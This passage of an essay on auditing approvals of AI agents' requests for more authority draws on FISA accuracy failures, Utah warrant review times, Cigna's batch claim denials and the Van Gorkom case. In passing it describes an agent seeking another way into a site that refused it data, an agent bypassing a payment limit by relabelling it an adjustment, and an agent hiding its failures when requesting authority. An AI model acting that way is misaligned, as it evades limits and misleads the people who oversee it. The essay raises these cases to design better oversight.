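OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Ending a pause like this also grants authority, usually wide authority, and the agent doesn't have to ask for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sorts the company's controls by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during internal use, and, at public release, adds protections against misuse and misalignment.

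An auditor can treat those stages as conditions and ask who decided that each model resuming work had met them, and based on what results. The results should include a test of the failure that led to the pause. For the Medicare agent, the test could use an imitation statistics site, built by people outside the training team, that refuses to give the model the data it needs. The record would state how many times the model stopped or asked for permission, and how many times it looked for another way into the site.

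## FBI surveillance applications: evidence, sources and omitted facts

A company deciding whether to turn its AI agents back on will hear mostly from the people who want them running. FBI surveillance applications are also one-sided, by design. When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected foreign agent or search their property, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that Congress created through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Nobody appears for the suspect, so the judge depends on the facts the government chooses to include.

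Judges grant both ordinary criminal wiretaps and FISA orders without the target present. A defendant may be able to challenge a criminal wiretap later, but FISA orders generally face no such challenge, according to *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), a report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. If a FISA application misleads the judge, there may never be an opposing party to point it out.

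The government has to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against a "US person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident, lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI can apply to renew it.

### From a case agent's file to a judge

In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded the following April with the Woods procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". They fit into the application process like this:

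1. The case agent, who works on the investigation, requests the surveillance. Supervisors and FBI lawyers approve the request, and a Justice Department lawyer drafts the application.
2. The case agent compiles a Woods File containing a document to support every factual assertion in the draft. FBI policy asks for the most authoritative document that exists. The agent also searches FBI databases to find out whether the target has been under criminal investigation or has worked as an FBI source.
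3. If the application relies on an informant, the case agent checks its description of the informant's reliability with the handling agent, who deals with that informant, or with another authorised official. The confirmation goes in the file.
4. The case agent signs a form affirming that every fact is accurate and documented. A supervisor reviews the file and signs too. A manager at headquarters verifies, under penalty of perjury, any facts that only headquarters can check.
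5. After senior FBI and Justice Department officials approve the application, the department files it with the court.
6. For a renewal, the case agent verifies every repeated fact again and documents the new ones.

The coding agents' logs have no equivalent of the second step. Codex's optional reason field could contain several factual claims, none of them linked to a document.

### What the court didn't learn about Carter Page

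The FBI obtained four successive orders to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) examined all four applications and, as CBS News reports, found 17 inaccuracies and omissions.

The applications overstated the record of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI relied on. They gave the impression that prosecutors had found his earlier information reliable enough to use in court, and that the FBI had corroborated more of it than it had. The case agents never got the handling agent's approval for this description, although the Woods procedures required it. The handling agent later told the inspectors that he would have refused.

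After the first order, the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted his reporting on several critical issues. The renewals still relied on Steele, and the court didn't learn of the contradictions. A Woods File could easily fail to reveal this, because Steele's own report would support any sentence that began "Steele reported that".

The court approved all four applications. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of them had lacked the evidence for probable cause.

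### 209 errors in 29 applications

The inspectors visited eight FBI field offices to find out whether the Page case was an exception. They selected 29 applications on US persons and tried to trace each factual statement to its Woods File. Inspector General Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, about 20 each on average.

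About half of the applications used information from informants, and many of the files for those applications lacked the required confirmation that the informants were reliable. Some agents told the inspectors that for renewals they checked only the new facts, because they had already verified the old ones. In one case, errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

The court then ordered the government to assess the errors. FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications, and the Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of them:

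| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application omitted that a target had made certain remarks to provoke the police |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | It named the wrong country, on the wrong continent, for a target's trip |
| Wrong date | 42 | It dated a review of records to November 2015 instead of July |
| Typographical | 38 | It misquoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
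| No support found anywhere | 17 | It said a source had heard something from the target's family |
| Wrong source | 15 | It credited social media for information from an informant |

The inspectors counted another 209 statements that the Woods File did not adequately support but for which the FBI later found support elsewhere. A wider FBI inventory showed that at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had a missing or incomplete file. That is about 2.6%, compared with 14% of the sample, but the two rates are hard to compare because the inspectors chose the sample by judgement and 183 is a minimum.

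Field offices rebuilt the missing files, and the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of them, without saying how many the offices had rebuilt. A file rebuilt in 2020 can show that a statement had support, but not that the case agent had seen that support before signing. Some agents had also kept one file for a whole series of renewals and removed documents no longer needed for the latest application, which left the earlier applications without their evidence.

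The inspectors could test a case agent's work by comparing the application with the file. For the supervisor's review, they generally found only a signature, which showed who had approved the application but not what they had checked. With more than 400 failures in 29 applications, it seems unlikely that every supervisor traced every fact. DOJ OIG recommended better evidence of the supervisor's review and asked the FBI to consider having someone independent verify the file.

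The FBI and the Justice Department already ran their own accuracy reviews, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would check. Agents could use the notice to gather missing documents. Even so, reviews of 42 applications found about 390 problems, and only three applications had none. The department has since stopped giving notice for its own reviews.

### Who decided which errors mattered

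The Justice Department and the FBI replied that only 4 of the 209 errors were material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause, and that none had undermined that decision. In the first 14 applications they assessed, the FBI counted about 2,651 factual assertions and flagged 64, an error rate of 2.4%, or between four and five errors per application.

One field office complained that the effort was going into "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of the facts that mattered. The complaint was reasonable, because a wrong month will rarely change a judge's decision, and documenting the month takes time an agent could spend looking for contrary evidence.

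The figure of four offers limited reassurance, because the Justice Department office that decides whether an error is material also drafts the applications and represents the government before the court. The Inspector General did not assess materiality himself. In 30 cases, FBI field staff said there was no error and the department's lawyers disagreed. One of these was a material omission that the field office had dismissed as "subjective". None of the roughly 390 problems found in earlier internal reviews had been classed as material, but about 250 came from FBI reviews whose results the department's lawyers hadn't formally received.

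The department ruled against itself in the Page case, so its conflict of interest doesn't prove its other judgements wrong. An auditor would still want to know who judged an error immaterial and whether that person had worked on the original request.

### An accurate file can omit the most important fact

DOJ OIG acknowledges that the Woods procedures don't address whether an application leaves out relevant facts. The inspectors' check of the 29 applications had the same limitation. They compared statements with the Woods Files but didn't search the wider case files for contrary evidence, so the applications probably had more problems than the 209 errors counted.

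The problem resembles Zhao's two histories that leave the same log. Suppose two investigations produce the same ten facts supporting surveillance, but in one the FBI also has an interview that contradicts three of those facts. If the case agent leaves out the interview, the two applications and their Woods Files are identical, and only someone with access to the case file could tell them apart.

A Woods File can expose an omission if the contrary fact appears in a document that the agent included for another reason. This is apparently how the omission about the remarks meant to provoke the police was found, since the supporting evidence explained why the target had made them. But Steele's source contradicted him in separate interviews, and an agent could leave the records of those interviews out of the file.

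The insurer could be misled in the same way. Suppose its claims agent handled 40 larger claims in a supervised trial and made serious mistakes on 12. In its request for a $25,000 limit, the agent describes eight claims that it settled correctly and attaches the full file for each. Every statement is true and documented, but user 17 sees eight successes out of eight instead of 28 out of 40.

Vague wording can also get around a check of this kind, because a document can always be found to support a statement loose enough to fit both an allegation and the failure to confirm it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Investigating FISA abuses in Crossfire Hurricane* (2026) quotes an FBI agent's testimony about the surveillance of Walid Phares, a Middle East expert who had advised the Romney and Trump campaigns. The agent said that by the third renewal, in about 2018, nothing had confirmed a large payment and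 a foreign meeting that were part of the original case. When he proposed corrections, he was told that the existing description was "broad enough" to cover the differing views. This is the account of the agent who lost the argument, and the other side's reasons aren't public.

### Disclosure duties and outside advisers

After the Page report, the court ordered the government to explain how it would fix the process and appointed an outside adviser (amicus curiae) to assess the answer. The adviser considered the FBI's plan insufficient. Among the changes that followed, field office agents replaced headquarters managers in July 2021 as the people who primarily swear to the facts. The managers typically hadn't known the cases in depth.

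In May 2020, Justice Department lawyers also began checking a sample of applications for omitted facts. They found these reviews useful but slow.

U.S. Congress' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) made disclosure a legal duty. The applicant must certify that a government lawyer has received all information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. The application itself must also include any potentially exculpatory information that the applicant knows of, unless it repeats what is already there, so that the judge does not depend on the lawyer to pass it on.

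Other provisions address the failures in the Page case more directly. If a fact comes solely from a political organisation, the application must name the organisation and explain how investigators corroborated the fact. A renewal application must summarise the intelligence obtained so far or explain why there is none. Where practicable, it goes to the judge who issued the original order. A false declaration to the court can lead to ten years in prison.

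The court must also appoint at least one lawyer to review applications that target US persons. The lawyer, who does not act as the target's advocate, gives the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses, and recommends approving, denying or changing the application, or asking for more information.

These duties still have gaps. An agent who never opened the contradictory interview can't disclose it. The Act requires the Attorney General to issue procedures for reviewing case files, which may help. The provision on the reviewing lawyer mentions only the application, so the lawyer may spot a weak argument but miss an interview the FBI left out. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress (2026) has sections on stronger accuracy procedures, outside advisers' access to information, and written records of the department's dealings with the court.

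There is some evidence that advisers affect the court's decisions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the court limited what the National Security Agency may disclose when it helps vet people entering the country, after an adviser warned that vetting could reveal Americans' identities. The article's author suspects that the limits go too far. An adviser who is paid to find problems can make an approver too cautious, so the record should include each objection and the approver's answer to it.

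### Searches that didn't count as searches

A March 2026 ruling exposed a different kind of gap. Section 702 of FISA lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the FBI can search the results for messages to or from Americans. Since 2024, FBI employees have generally needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for such a search, and have had to write down its factual basis. The FBI must keep that statement, the search term, the date and the searcher's identity.

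IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that analysts could get around these steps with a filter. They ran a broad search and then narrowed the results to one American. The agencies hadn't treated the narrowing as a new search, but the court reportedly disagreed. Its opinion was still secret in late October, more than a month after the legal deadline for releasing it, so the details remain uncertain. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the government now records uses of the FBI's filter as separate searches.

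Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that the unlogged searches also escaped audits and the annual count. This makes two encouraging figures less reliable. In October 2025, the Inspector General put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.6% for the year to April, though he declined to conclude that its problems were entirely in the past. That rate can only cover searches the auditors knew about. The FBI's reported searches for Americans also fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, but the true size of that fall depends on how often analysts used the filter instead.

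Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under the March order until March 2027. The disclosure duties for ordinary FISA applications are in a different part of the Act and didn't lapse.

An AI agent could avoid making a request in much the same way. If the insurer's agent may pay $5,000 without asking and may also "adjust" a claim it has already paid, it could add $8,000 as an adjustment without approval. The insurer should therefore define what needs approval by its effect, here the total paid on a claim, rather than by which function the agent calls.

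### Fields for an authority request

The FBI's experience suggests that the insurer should require five fields before user 17 considers the new limit. The figures and deadlines below are invented.

| Field | Contents | In the insurer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim support | Each factual statement, with a copy of the document behind it | The claims and calculation behind a stated error rate of 0.8% |
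| Source reliability | Each source's past performance, confirmed by someone who knows it | The fraud team's account of how often the vendor's fraud score has been wrong |
| Who gathered the evidence | Who collected each item, and who chose what to include | The agent picked the eight example claims |
| Known conflicting evidence | Contrary facts, and where the requester looked for them | 12 serious mistakes in the 40-claim trial |
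| Duty to correct | Who must report an error or a change, to whom and by when | The claims manager tells user 17 within two days |

The fourth field should be mandatory. "None found" is useful only if the requester lists the files it searched, so that an auditor can search them too. To address the field office's complaint about perfect binders, the insurer could require full support only for facts that might change the answer and spot-check the rest. Someone other than the requester would have to decide which facts need full support.

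The duty to correct errors also needs a set date for checking the facts. FBI agents are supposed to verify their facts again every 90 days because the surveillance order expires. Claude Code's new default has no expiry date, so nothing forces Anthropic to revisit the evidence for it.

### Where an AI agent differs from an FBI agent

An AI system's request for more authority resembles an FBI surveillance application in the ways that matter most for omissions. In both, the requester seeks approval, knows more than the approver and chooses the evidence, and nobody present has a reason to argue against the request. The inspectors worried about confirmation bias among FBI agents, and a model trained to finish tasks may be just as selective with evidence.

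An FBI agent who signs a false declaration risks prison, but an AI agent that certifies its own request risks nothing, so a person or company has to sign the certification and answer for it. Whoever signs should have checked the evidence. Otherwise the insurer will repeat the FBI's old arrangement, in which a manager swore to facts that somebody else knew.

It may be easier to establish what an AI agent knew than what an FBI agent knew, because a system outside the AI agent's control can log every document the agent retrieves. A separate program could then list the documents it opened but didn't cite, and user 17 could check them for the missing 12 mistakes. The log wouldn't help if the agent never retrieved the trial results, or had seen them only in an earlier session. "Known to the requester" should therefore include whatever the insurer's own files contain about the agent.

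The insurer also has less excuse than the FBI for hearing only one side. The FBI can't ask a suspected spy to comment on an application, but the insurer can ask its claims handlers, complaints department and customers who disputed a payment. It could also assign a person or a second AI model to argue against the request, as long as that critic can read the full claims files and not just the agent's submission.

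Volume is the main obstacle to copying the Woods procedures. The FBI made 3,399 applications on US persons in five years, or about 680 a year. OpenAI's reviewer handled more than that in one snapshot of internal use. Nobody could compile a Woods File for each of those, and a single test run doesn't need one. The effort makes sense for standing rules and changes of role, where one approval may cover thousands of later actions. Approvers also have to decide how long to spend reading the file, as do judges who sign ordinary search warrants.

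## Utah warrants and Cigna claims: what review time can show

Police in Utah usually apply for a warrant to search a phone or a house through an online system called e-Warrants. The officer fills in a template with sworn facts, and the on-call judge gets an email or text, opens the application and decides whether to approve it. The system logs, to the second, when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides, and when the officer serves the warrant.

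The time of opening is the most useful of these to an auditor, who can't otherwise tell an hour in the queue from an hour of reading. In *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley say they know of no other state that records it. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) gives an earlier Utah count of two dozen approvals within a minute among more than 8,400 warrants, or 0.3%, apparently timed from the officer's request. *Unwarranted Warrants* counts 3,684 decisions within a minute of opening among 33,465 applications, or 11%. The counts cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from measuring from different starting points.

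### Three minutes per warrant

The study covers applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
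| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

Judges offered the researchers several innocent explanations for these times. Drink-driving warrants are formulaic and urgent, and judges approve them faster, with a median of 1:58. But excluding them raises the median approval time only to 3:11. Excluding resubmissions, where a judge may need to check only the corrected part, adds three seconds.

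Denials take more than twice as long as approvals, which is odd because a judge can deny a warrant as soon as one required element is missing but has to check all of them before approving. The researchers infer that judges start out expecting to approve. The software may also contribute, because a judge has to give a reason for denying an application, while an approved warrant comes mostly filled in. A company that adds a reason field to its approval prompts should require it for approvals too, or approving will be easier than denying.

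Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio, in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own data show judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The judiciary's 12 minutes and the study's three minutes could both be right, because the first is a mean and the second is a median. In the study's own data, the mean was almost 23 minutes, and it fell to about nine when the researchers removed 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours. The longest lasted 126 days, which presumably included time when nobody was reading the warrant.

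The researchers have no independent measure of which applications deserved approval, so they can't say how many decisions were wrong. They also lack the text of the denied applications, but they read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with weak grounds. In a separate sample of very fast approvals, a judge had taken 39 seconds to approve a warrant that authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case but named no owner or place. That omission is better evidence of a hurried review than the 39 seconds alone, because anyone reading the warrant carefully should have noticed it.

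### The reading-time floor

Review time becomes more informative when an auditor compares it with the length of the material. The reading-time floor is the shortest time in which anyone could plausibly have read it:

*floor = number of words ÷ fastest plausible reading speed*

The auditor should choose a generous reading speed, so that only implausible claims fail. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average. Judges are probably faster, since they know the format. The highest speed in the Utah study is 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for key words than to reading.

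One affidavit in the study had nearly 2,700 words of dense facts supporting a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds. Even at 650 words a minute, reading it all would take about 4 minutes 9 seconds, and an ordinary reader would need over 11 minutes. At the faster speed, the judge could have read about 500 words in 46 seconds, less than a fifth of the document.

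The judge therefore didn't read the full affidavit during that review, but might have read the same text earlier, for example in an application to search another suspect in the same case. An auditor can check for that by looking for a similar document that the same judge had already opened.

The interval between opening and deciding includes all the reading the judge did in that review, plus anything else the judge did in the meantime. An interval below the floor therefore shows that the reading time was below it too, but an interval above the floor doesn't show whether the judge read everything.

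The same reasoning applies to the waiting times that Claude Code can record. The wait includes any delay before the developer notices the prompt, so it is an upper limit on how long they spent reading. A developer who approves a 100-word script after two seconds hasn't read it, because reading it would take at least about nine seconds. A ten-minute wait doesn't show whether they read it. Standard reading speeds don't fit code or tables well, so a company would need to time competent colleagues on samples and use the fastest time as the minimum.

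Conclusions about large numbers of reviews depend heavily on the assumed reading speed. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the approved affidavits. The median affidavit is 979 words long, which takes 2:48 to read at 350 words a minute, almost exactly the median approval time. At 650 words a minute it takes only 1:30, and the share that judges couldn't have finished would be much smaller. Comparing medians gives only a rough check. The factual part is about half of an affidavit. Its median length is 465 words, which an ordinary reader can finish in two minutes, so many of the three-minute reviews could have covered everything that mattered.

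The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This is weaker evidence of careless reading than it sounds, because a few screens left open for hours can hide a relationship in the rest of the data. When they controlled for other factors, every 600 extra words was associated with about one extra minute of review.

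Review time is even harder to use for comparing approvers with each other. Utah judges' reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year on the bench, and judges who had been criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than the others. Experienced judges may be faster because they know where to look or because they have stopped checking carefully. Planting bad requests as a test can help distinguish these explanations, which review time alone can't do. An approver who decides in 40 seconds and still catches nearly every bad request is probably an expert.

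### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used doctors to deny claims. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

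Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. ProPublica attributes the average to Cigna's documents but doesn't explain the calculation. The doctors signed claims in batches, so probably nobody timed each one separately. The natural method would be to divide the time spent signing by the number of claims, in which case 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each took 100 hours across all the doctors. The former doctor's description implies only 0.2 seconds per claim, so the documents may have counted time between batches, or the doctor may have been describing a quick batch.

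Both figures are far below the minimum time anyone would need to read the documents. A person reading 650 words a minute can read 13 words in 1.2 seconds, too few to cover a patient's file.

The review time doesn't show that the denials were wrong, though. If a procedure is useless for an illness, a doctor could decide that once and apply the answer to thousands of claims. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it roughly this way. He said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

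The decision to put a procedure on the list was therefore the one worth auditing, because it worked as a standing rule. A record exists for one such decision. In a 2014 internal presentation about adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, and acknowledged "a negative customer experience". It added the test. An auditor would want to see the medical evidence for that decision and find out who had judged it, and could learn much more from this than from timing the signatures.

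The signatures wrongly suggested that someone had reviewed each case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director saying that his $350 vitamin D test was "not medically necessary". The same director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. An accurate record of the first denial would have shown that software had applied a rule and nobody had opened the file.

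Few patients pursue a denial as far as van Terheyden did. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were right. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, which gave them a reason to work fast.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect payment and not care. It declined to answer further questions.

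### The lawsuit and state law

Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025, a federal court in California dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, along with other claims by three of them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the remaining plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The allegation about medical review has not yet gone to trial.

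Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. California's regulations, for example, call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Some states have since passed stricter laws. Since January 2025, California has required insurers that use AI, an algorithm or another software tool in their reviews to have a licensed professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Because the law covers other software tools too, it matters less whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

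A signature can't show that an insurer followed either law, but a log showing that the doctor never opened the file would be strong evidence that the insurer followed neither.

### What to log

The basic test needs only two timestamps, but a few more fields make it much harder for a reviewer to pass without reading. The last column continues the example of user 17, who opened the insurer's file at 13:40 and approved the new limit at 14:02.

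| Field | What it adds | User 17 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Time of opening | Separates reading from time in the queue | 13:40 |
| Items opened | Shows which documents the approver could have read | Summary and loss figures; not the 40-claim trial |
| Active time | Leaves out periods when nothing happened on screen | 9 of 22 minutes |
| Concurrent requests | Stops the same minutes from counting several times | Four others open |
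| Batch size | Shows how many decisions one click settled | 1 |
| Deadline, and who set it | Shows whether time was short, and why | 14:00, set by the claims agent |
| Questions asked | Shows what the approver wanted to know | None |

If the whole file has 9,000 words, the minimum review time is just under 14 minutes, so the 22-minute interval passes. But the record of items opened shows that user 17 never looked at the trial that counted against the request, so the review was still incomplete.

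The nine minutes of active time are below the floor, but that alone doesn't rule out a full reading. Software usually measures activity by scrolling, typing and mouse movements, so it misses time spent reading a still page or a printout. Reading time can therefore exceed active time, though it can't exceed the interval between opening and deciding. The low figure is still a reason for the auditor to ask user 17 what happened.

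Concurrent requests matter because their review intervals can overlap. If user 17 opens five files at 13:40 and approves them all at 14:02, the log shows 22 minutes for each, or 110 minutes in total. Only 22 minutes passed, so the average was at most 4.4 minutes per file. The Utah study cites reports that the judge who approved the search of Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, during which police killed her, signed five no-knock warrants within 12 minutes.

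Batch approval can be legitimate when the items are essentially the same. Utah officers sometimes submit warrant applications that differ only in the suspect's name, and a judge who has read one needs little time for the next. In such cases, the record should link each approval to the document the approver read and list what differed. The former employees' accounts suggest that Cigna's reviewers signed off on batches without reading even one file, so there would have been no document to link to.

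The record needs to include who set the deadline, if anyone did, because the approver can often ask for more time when the deadline comes from whoever wants the approval. This applies when an agent marks its own request as urgent, or when a bidder sets the timetable, as happened before the two-hour board meeting in the next section. Other deadlines are outside anyone's control. For example, alcohol disappears from a suspect's blood whatever the police do.

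A question from an approver is one of the few log entries that can show they engaged with the file. An approver who asks why the accuracy figure covers only claims under $5,000 has evidently looked at the figure. Tech Policy Press argues that the older warrant process, in which officers had to answer the judge's questions, discouraged weak applications because it was inconvenient. Utah's judges now rarely contact the officer before deciding. An approval screen should make it easy to send questions back and should store each question with its answer.

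### Forced delays

A company could try to prevent quick approvals by disabling the button for a minute. de Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a timer would help with warrants, since the officer would wait longer but the judge might not read any more. They argue this without testing it, but an approver could easily get around the timer. User 17 could open ten requests, do something else, and approve them all when the buttons became active. The log would then show longer review times, and an auditor would lose the clearest sign that nobody was reading the requests.

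In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested three ways of slowing people down when they have AI advice. People had to wait for the AI's recommendation, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing them the recommendation and an explanation straight away. People disliked the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

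This result offers only limited support for a timer on the approve button. It combines waiting with two other designs, and people waited before they saw the advice, with only the problem to think about. A permission prompt shows the agent's proposal first. The closest equivalent for the insurer would be to show user 17 the claims data, ask what limit they would set, and only then reveal that the agent wants $25,000. The insurer could test this by using the new screen for a random half of its requests and comparing how many seeded requests approvers catch in each half.

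An earlier study that de Figueiredo co-wrote found that judges facing a deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes, although later research found mixed evidence for the increase in mistakes.

### Surveillance, and when speed is right

Logging active time requires monitoring staff as they work. Software that detects an idle screen can also count keystrokes or take screenshots, and managers may use those data to judge someone's breaks. Staff who know this have a reason to move the mouse just to appear active. The insurer needs to know only which documents user 17 opened and roughly how long that user was active, so it can discard everything else. It should tell staff what it records and keep the data from the people who decide their pay.

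The Utah researchers took similar care to keep the judges anonymous. They identified judges by random numbers and combined the three districts with so few judges that readers might have recognised them. They also suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on a warrant, and recommend that judges ask for their own figures. Giving approvers private feedback seems a good first use of the data, since it may change their habits without ranking them against each other. A company could reserve named records for investigating particular decisions and for random checks, in which a second person reviews the same request.

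A minimum review time for every request would be a mistake. A developer doesn't need a minute to approve a test run, and a refusal can be quick when one fact rules the request out. If user 17 has no power to set limits, they can refuse the agent's request after reading one sentence. An approver may also have to let an agent shut down a compromised server before reading the full report. The record should then show that the approver acted on a summary because of the emergency, who will read the rest, and by when.

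## Trans Union's board and nineteen crises: judging whether a decision was informed

An emergency can justify approving something based on a summary. Trans Union, which leased out railway cars, faced no emergency in September 1980, when its directors agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. Shareholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors' decision had not been informed. Delaware law governs many of the largest US companies, and the case is still the best-known ruling on what makes a business decision informed.

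### What the directors heard on 20 September

Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, was close to retirement. Trans Union had tax credits that it earned too little taxable income to use, and he began to consider selling the company. He settled on a price of $55 a share by himself, without basing it on what the company was worth. His finance staff had roughly calculated that a buyer who borrowed to purchase Trans Union could repay the loan out of the company's own cash very easily at $50 a share, but only with great difficulty at $60.

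On 13 September, Van Gorkom proposed $55 to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker accepted the price but wanted the board's answer by Sunday evening, 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors why. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, thought the price was too low.

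Nine of the ten directors attended. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes about an agreement he hadn't read. Copies arrived too late to study, and the directors had no written summary of the terms and no document supporting the price. Van Gorkom didn't mention that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it. Romans told them he thought $55 was at the low end of the fair range. According to several directors, a lawyer warned that shareholders might sue if the board refused the offer.

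The court went through the questions that nobody asked:

- why Romans put $55 at the bottom of his range
- what his study covered, and whether the directors could see it
- whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours that remained
- how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55
- how the sale would affect shareholders' taxes
- how the parties had set the price of a million extra shares promised to Pritzker

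No one suggested adjourning or asking Pritzker for more time. The board approved the sale, and that evening Van Gorkom signed the agreement, which no director had read, at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

The first two questions would probably have been enough. Romans later testified that his study tested whether a buyer could carry the debt and didn't value the company. He was in the room, so the board could have learned the most important missing fact by asking him one question.

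### The test and its limits

Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. While the presumption holds, judges don't ask whether the decision was wise. Anyone who challenges a decision as uninformed must show that the directors failed to inform themselves beforehand of "all material information reasonably available to them", and that this failure was gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse.

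Information is material if a reasonable person would consider it important to the decision. The test covers only material information that the directors could have found. The insurer's 40-claim trial, with its 12 serious mistakes, meets both conditions because it concerns larger claims and is in the insurer's own files.

The court held that a board may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and needn't hire an outside valuer or read every contract word for word. But the report has to address the question the board is deciding, and the person giving it has to know the subject. Van Gorkom's talk didn't qualify because he hadn't read the agreement he was describing, and Romans' remarks didn't because his study was about something else. User 17 could likewise rely on a fraud team that had examined larger claims, but not on an agent's summary of files the agent had never opened.

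### How the court used the record

The directors argued that they had reconsidered the sale in October and January, and that they knew much more by then. The court refused to count this later knowledge in judging whether the September decision was informed. It accepted that a board can cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it properly, but treated that as a separate question.

The directors also said that they had approved the sale on two conditions: Trans Union could accept a better offer, and it could share confidential information with other bidders. Neither condition appeared in the minutes, the notes or the resolution. The signed agreement contained only a vague sentence acknowledging that the directors might have competing duties to shareholders. The directors never produced the version put before them in September, despite repeated demands, and never called the lawyer who had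 advised them. The court inferred that the September version and the lawyer's testimony would have hurt their case.

An auditor should be careful with this kind of inference, since a point may be missing from the minutes only because the secretary wrote little. The court had stronger grounds because several documents omitted the same point and the people relying on the conditions controlled the evidence.

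In October, the board approved changes to the agreement based on a description, before anyone had written them down. Van Gorkom believed the changes would let Trans Union look freely for other buyers. The text that arrived two days later did allow this, but it also made it harder to leave the deal with Pritzker. Van Gorkom signed it without checking, which bound the company to terms the board had not seen.

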